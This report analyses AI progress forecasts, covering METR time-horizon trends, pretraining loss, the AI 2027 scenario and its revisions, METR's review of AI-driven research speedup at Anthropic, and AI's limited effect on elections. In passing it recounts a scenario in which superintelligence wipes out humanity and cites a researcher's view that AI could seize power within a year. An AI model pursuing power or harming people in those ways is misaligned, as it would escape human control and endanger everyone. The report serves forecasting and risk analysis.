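METR had tried to address the problem in January by enlarging its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The top of the error range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6, a month later, it was more than five times. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In May it added a warning to its results that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

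The new tasks also changed the trend, even though the models were the same. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The old trend, starting from the old estimate for Opus 4.5, would have reached about 475 hours after three years, while the new one reaches 1,800. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considers the new set better overall. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but METR had not retested any model from before 2023.

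The time a task takes humans may not be an even measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

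That could make progress look faster than it was in the years when models were crossing the easy stretch. GPT-4 was near the bottom of it in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was beyond it in February 2025. But growth did not slow much afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the easy stretch can't explain this growth because both models were already beyond it.

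Errors in the human timings seem to matter less for the slope. METR often has only a few human attempts per task and discards failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for both and found that a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects all tasks in the same proportion raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. This is more reassuring about METR's trend than about three-year forecasts, because shortening a 131-day doubling time by 10% nearly doubles the projection. ErnestScribbler also could not check whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR estimates.

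### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next version on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

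This allows a check on the projections from Opus 4.5, but only a rough one because the tasks had changed again. After one year, the three doubling times imply about 19, 37 and 93 hours. A working week of 40 hours is closest to the middle figure, so the slowest trend now looks hard to defend. Forty hours is also at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess of more than 100 hours, although the year had six weeks left.

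If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, growing by a factor of 1,024. A 40-hour horizon would then reach about 41,000 hours by late 2029, or 20 years of one person's work.

It is unclear what such a number would mean. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task must depend on one another. Cotra points out that very few tasks are long in this sense. Teams divide a year-long software project into pieces that take days or weeks, so agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Their measured horizon could then rise sharply without a similar increase in ability. She doubts that dividing the work would fully succeed, since splitting a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months.

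The update also found that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easy for code and mathematics but hard for a choice of research direction. A horizon measured mostly on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while models improve more slowly at other work.

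Evidence from actual workplaces supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times the figure from Google. Some of that gap may come from converting one measure into another, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a projected horizon as a forecast of how much of a job AI will be able to take over.

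### Looking for a trend break in pretraining loss

Time horizons measure a finished system, with all its training and tools. Researchers might be able to detect a change in the underlying rate of progress from pretraining loss, because it measures a model at an earlier stage, when it has only learned to predict text. This would not require timing people on tasks.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100%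 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code, a measure he wanted developers to adopt as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham got their sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. In a year, the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 43% to 44% at the earlier rate, or to 50% at the later rate.

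The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

One explanation, which gw suggests, is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to expand pretraining for two years. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) fit this account. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the 2026 improvement therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had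 reached with GPT-4.5.

Another possibility is that research has become faster, partly because AI now does some of it, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If so, loss is more likely to keep falling quickly than if the cause was a backlog that OpenAI has already used up.

The break could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict and raise the loss per token, so if the published figures do not correct for the change, they may understate earlier progress. The old trend would then look too flat and the break too sharp. But a change in 2024 cannot explain why loss kept falling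 from one model to the next in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data might explain it, since the sample is all code. In that case, loss on other text would have fallen less.

### Why other measures show no break in 2026

If OpenAI's models suddenly began improving seven times faster, capability tests should show some sign of it, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR has a break when the speedup would have started.

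METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. A model's results depend both on how well it predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly through longer reasoning before 2026 and more through better prediction since. Capability could then have risen fairly steadily while loss stayed flat and later dropped. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so they would reflect gains of either kind.

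METR presents this as a hypothesis. A test that strictly limited how much models could write would help to check it, and should show less progress before 2026 and a clearer break afterwards if the hypothesis is right. Epoch AI's work offers a partial precedent. The only measure on which it found no acceleration in 2024 was based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

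Kaplan published Anthropic's data on 4 December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change was less clear because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. This partly supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but a backlog at OpenAI would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster too.

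The actual levels of loss are not comparable because the companies used different text samples and, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic splits words into more tokens. The later pieces of a word are easy to guess, so the extra tokens lower the average loss without making the model better.

Capability growth has also sped up at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, possibly when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. If that is right, a forecaster should use the faster slope for the next three years but not assume that it will keep getting steeper.

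## AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI progress keeps getting faster. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a story that runs from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Both described themselves as highly uncertain, but the story gave dates and figures that people could check.

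In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By the end of 2026 they make its research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives by the end of that year, and in one of the story's two endings it wipes out humanity.

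### How the authors chose 2027

*AI 2027* used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's trend in time horizons to the length such a system was expected to need. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a machine learning research benchmark, then added time for the ways real engineering is harder. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the models being wrong. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, gave the latest forecast in the project, 2032. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) explains that its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress.

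The story reaches superintelligence in 2027 because Kokotajlo thought that was the most likely single year. His median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, was already 2028. The two differ because superintelligence could not arrive much sooner than 2027 but could arrive decades later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives it a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 49% in all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not reach 50% until late 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as a scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed.

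Writing a forecast as a story also tends to make events happen too soon. The writer picks what will most likely happen at each step, and the most likely delay is usually shorter than the average delay. If each of ten steps most likely takes two months but takes three on average, the story ends after 20 months, while the real events would take about 30.

Several newspapers later compared the original most likely year with results from a newer model that were closer to a median, which exaggerated how far the authors had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks did move from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

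### How AI could speed up its own development

The story depends on a feedback loop. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI, which helps the researchers more.

Two things weaken the loop. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster does not supply more of it. Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. Cotra estimates that to double the pace of overall progress, AI would have to increase research labour roughly tenfold, as if every researcher thought and worked ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve as much. Progress comes from both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the rate of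 improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra's estimate is higher because it also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Whether the loop strengthens or fades makes an enormous difference to a three-year forecast. The table measures progress in years at the old rate:

| What happens to the speed-up | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
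| It vanishes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It stays at double | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| It starts at double and doubles every year | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 | about 20 |

The last row assumes that the speed-up grows continuously, so progress runs at 2 × 2^t times the old rate after t years. Over half of its 20 years of progress come in the final year. After one year, the second and third rows differ by less than a year of progress, so a forecaster could easily fail to tell them apart while there was still time to prepare.

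### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors revised their medians for expert-level AI several times in the first year:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their forecasts later during 2025, partly because progress was slightly slower than they had expected and partly because they corrected and then replaced their model. Lifland also took account of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools.

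In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

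The average included measures that have little to do with the feedback loop. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, on which the story depends, was at only 17% of the prediction, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research at the start. A reply from the AI 2027 side noted that leading companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research.

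In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts for an automated coder earlier. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one year.

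FutureSearch moved its forecast only from 2032 to 2031, and pointed out parts of the story that resembled the news. Anthropic's Mythos had developed strong hacking skills as a by-product of learning to code, as OpenBrain's AI does in the story, and Anthropic had restricted access to it. Such parallels are hard to score because a reader can pick the matches after the event. The story also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

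By August the forecasters had two further ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates the second. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the estimated date is May 2028.

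The starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study suggested 1.04 to 1.2 times normal speed, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about four times. With the other guesses unchanged, a starting figure of 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and a figure of four would move it to autumn 2027.

In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would still not exist in October 2070. The authors also raised their estimate of how fast AI was progressing to between 70% and 90% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted.

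The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. This means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the author who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

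### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main cause was a report that METR had published five days earlier. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they studied results from released and unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

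The main public evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR settled on a speedup of about 2 times, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

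METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other factors had contributed substantially in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% is a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Less than a year earlier, the speed-up of research had been the story's worst-scoring prediction.

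Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, which matters most to the feedback loop.

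Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

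METR's range for the speed-up, from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, produces widely different three-year forecasts. If the speed-up stays constant, three years would bring between 3.9 and 9 years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles every year, they would bring between about 13 and 30 years of progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

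### Was AI the cause?

nostalgebraist, who noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, argues that Anthropic's jump may be a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. If Anthropic's jump had the same cause, the company has caught up with a method that its rival already used, and there is no reason to expect its speed to double again.

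METR's report partly agrees, since it gives other factors a larger role in late 2025. It claims that AI explains why progress is still fast a year later, but Anthropic removed the reasons for that claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They are evidence against a single jump in capability, but reinforcement learning could also have produced a lasting increase in speed.

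Evidence from OpenAI should help, because AI that greatly speeds up research at one company ought to do the same at a close rival. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's report on its research as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers there were using about ten times as many tokens as in July and changing far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising, as one would expect if computing power for experiments had become the bottleneck. However, the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast in 2026.

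Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. His lower estimate of AI's share, less than half, implies a factor below 1.4 rather than 1.7 on the same logarithmic scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that METR studied only AI research. He argues that an AI could surpass every human at AI research and still lack the data to master other work, and that METR's report gives people who expect that mastery to take a long time no reason to change their minds. This seems right, and it makes the November forecast of AI that automates all white-collar work much weaker than the forecast of an AI researcher.

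### Flaws in the models

Critics found problems in the original AI 2027 model within months. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about four years even if it starts at one second, so the measured horizon of current AI hardly affects the forecast. AI 2027 justifies this general kind of curve by arguing that an AI able to do every human task, however long, would have an infinite horizon. That is a fair reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speedup has started or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

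The authors also conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of their model. The error affected their later grading, because time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph but 104% of the pace in a typical run. In August they acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, which is why they added the other two methods.

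An older forecast, Cotra's Bio Anchors model of 2020, underestimated algorithmic progress. It used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to estimate how much computing power developers would need to train transformative AI. It then forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to project when they could afford that much, and its median was about 2050. In a later review, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander judged that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

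The 30% figure came mainly from one paper about one image recognition task. In both Bio Anchors and the August 2026 forecast, much careful modelling depended on a single number that nobody had measured well.

### Good updating or a weak model?

Forecasters can reasonably revise often, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they can, they should make the change now. Kokotajlo's medians moved later three times after April 2025 and then began moving earlier, which is too short a record to show a pattern. Lifland's record from 2021 to April 2025 looks worse. His median for expert-level AI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time. He was probably reacting too little to each piece of news, much as forecasters did on AI benchmarks.

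The November revision is a more serious test. Less than three months before METR's report, the forecasters' most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Suppose a report like METR's had a 70% chance of appearing if the speed-up was that large and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The probability should then rise from 4% to only about 23%. Anyone who is much more confident than that must either think the report was stronger evidence or reject the 4%. The forecasters treated METR's finding as a sign that their model was wrong and looked for the reason, but did not reach a firm answer.

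They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. Simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these started from METR's findings or from Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because his three methods gave similar dates. That agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, though he tried not to look at the results while doing so.

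The authors' surprise is partly excusable, because they could not see Anthropic's unreleased models in August. Other well-informed people were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a large revision in November had been ignoring what the companies were already saying. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

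On balance, the revisions reveal a weak model more than an unwillingness to learn. AI Futures Project published its mistakes and moved its forecasts in the direction of the evidence. But its model gave under 4% probability to something that probably happened within three months, so it was overconfident about the quantity that matters most. More data may not fix this quickly. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should narrow the forecast, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress slowed, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

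### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The authors' latest dates assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI down. Until August 2026, they had not settled whether to assume this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that their supporting documents implied the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some authors were forecasting as though there would be none.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and his first concern was AI that builds the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause and thinks AI systems could seize power within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures team also wants a pause, so it is trying to prevent what it forecasts.

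To estimate what will actually happen, a reader also has to forecast whether governments or companies will slow AI development. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The chance of a slowdown also depends on the forecast, because alarming dates make governments and companies more likely to act. If they do act and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to score the original prediction, because it assumed no intervention.

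## AI and elections: a feared harm compared with the record

Since at least 2018, researchers have warned that AI would help people spread convincing lies in large volumes during elections. Enough elections have taken place since then to compare the warnings with what happened. The harm depended on propagandists' choices and voters' attention as well as on the technology.

### The staged release of GPT-2

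In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, as measured by the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company released those versions one at a time over nine months so that it could study the risks along the way. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate, out of 10, the credibility of text from three of the versions.

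| Release in 2019 | Size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

GPT-2's text was already good enough for propaganda. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause.

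Yet when OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had been watching forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing the model, which they attributed to news coverage of its release, but the people involved seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to watch, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

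According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. The delay was probably not the main reason so little misuse appeared. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students published a similar model. The 774-million version, whose output readers found almost as credible as the largest version's, had also been public for over two months.

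Brundage, Avin and colleagues had described similar fears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a year before GPT-2. The 26 authors, including Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, considered technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Their political scenarios included realistic fake videos of leaders, personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and bots that drown out real information with noise. They offered these scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the paper. But they were roughly right about the technology. In January 2024, less than a year after the five years ended, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

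### What researchers counted in 2024

More than two billion people voted in 2024, and many experts expected AI to cause trouble. In January, the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes warnings that the US presidential election would be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud.

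Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, confirmed 16 cases of viral AI disinformation during the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined (IET, 2024). In January 2025 the institute told a parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that such disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell explains in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that false statements by politicians and influencers were much more common, and that people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

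A count of viral cases leaves out anything that spread through private messages, or through thousands of slightly different posts that each reached a few people. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's original fear was about cheap text in bulk. AI could also have shifted a result by half a percentage point, enough to decide a very close race, and researchers might not be able to separate its effect from that of the rest of the campaign.

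WIRED magazine collected 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that 39 of them involved no intent to deceive. One candidate in California, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

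WIRED could list only the cases that someone had noticed, and the best fakes are the hardest to notice. A bigger weakness is that the cost estimates price one fake at a time. Almost any campaign can afford $300 for a video, but 10,000 different messages at that price would cost $3 million. The study therefore provides good evidence about individual deepfakes but little about mass production.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had data that outside researchers lacked. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation fact-checkers rated during major elections. If the total included misinformation on other subjects, such as health, AI's share of political misinformation was higher. Fact-checkers also cannot check every post or recognise all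 AI content, and Meta had an interest in reporting that its platforms were safe.

None of these methods found a fake that transformed a national campaign on its own. All of them could miss AI text that looked like ordinary writing, but they would be much less likely to miss a fake with such a large effect.

### Why AI changed so little

The poor quality of the fakes may explain why particular campaigns failed, but it doesn't explain why there were so few good ones. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good, Research Finds* (2024) attributes their small effect to poor quality. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) describes one clumsy operation, a network with links to Russia that used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a slant. Its articles attracted few readers, and many still contained the instructions to the chatbot. But the Biden recording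 shows that making a usable fake voice was already easy, and Stockwell reports that some voters could not tell whether election material was real.

A better explanation is that propagandists already had simple methods that worked. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or none at all, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the US election. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. PolitiFact reports that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories before the US vote, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's hurricane relief.

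Producing more false stories also does not give voters more time to read them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* identifies attention as the main bottleneck, because a false story has to compete with everything else people could read or watch. Kapoor and Narayanan argued before the elections that AI would make misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. They later assessed their own prediction, which calls for some caution, but they had explained their reasoning in advance and it fits the evidence.

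Safeguards probably helped a little. Meta says its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading US politicians in the month before the election. The refusals probably prevented fewer deepfakes than that, since some people were probably joking or trying repeatedly, and anyone determined could use another generator. The US communications regulator fined the person behind the fake Biden call $6 million, which may have deterred others, as PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt. But if safeguards were the main reason AI did so little visible harm in 2024, more harm should have appeared where they were weak. Clegg writes that some influence operations moved to platforms with fewer safeguards, such as X and Telegram, yet the record for 2024 shows no clear effect on election results.

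Software that detects AI text was too unreliable to have made much difference. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2. If a detector with that detection rate also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 articles came from AI, it would flag 95 AI articles and 495 human ones. Of the articles it flagged, 84% would be human-written.

### Persuasion experiments and the 2026 midterms

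*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants in total, on how reading AI-written messages affects people's attitudes. The messages changed attitudes to several policies, including divisive ones such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

The results offer less support for the fear of personalised propaganda. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive conversations with AI were clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. If that holds outside the laboratory, a campaign would gain little from tailoring its message to each voter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct participants' misconceptions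 about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

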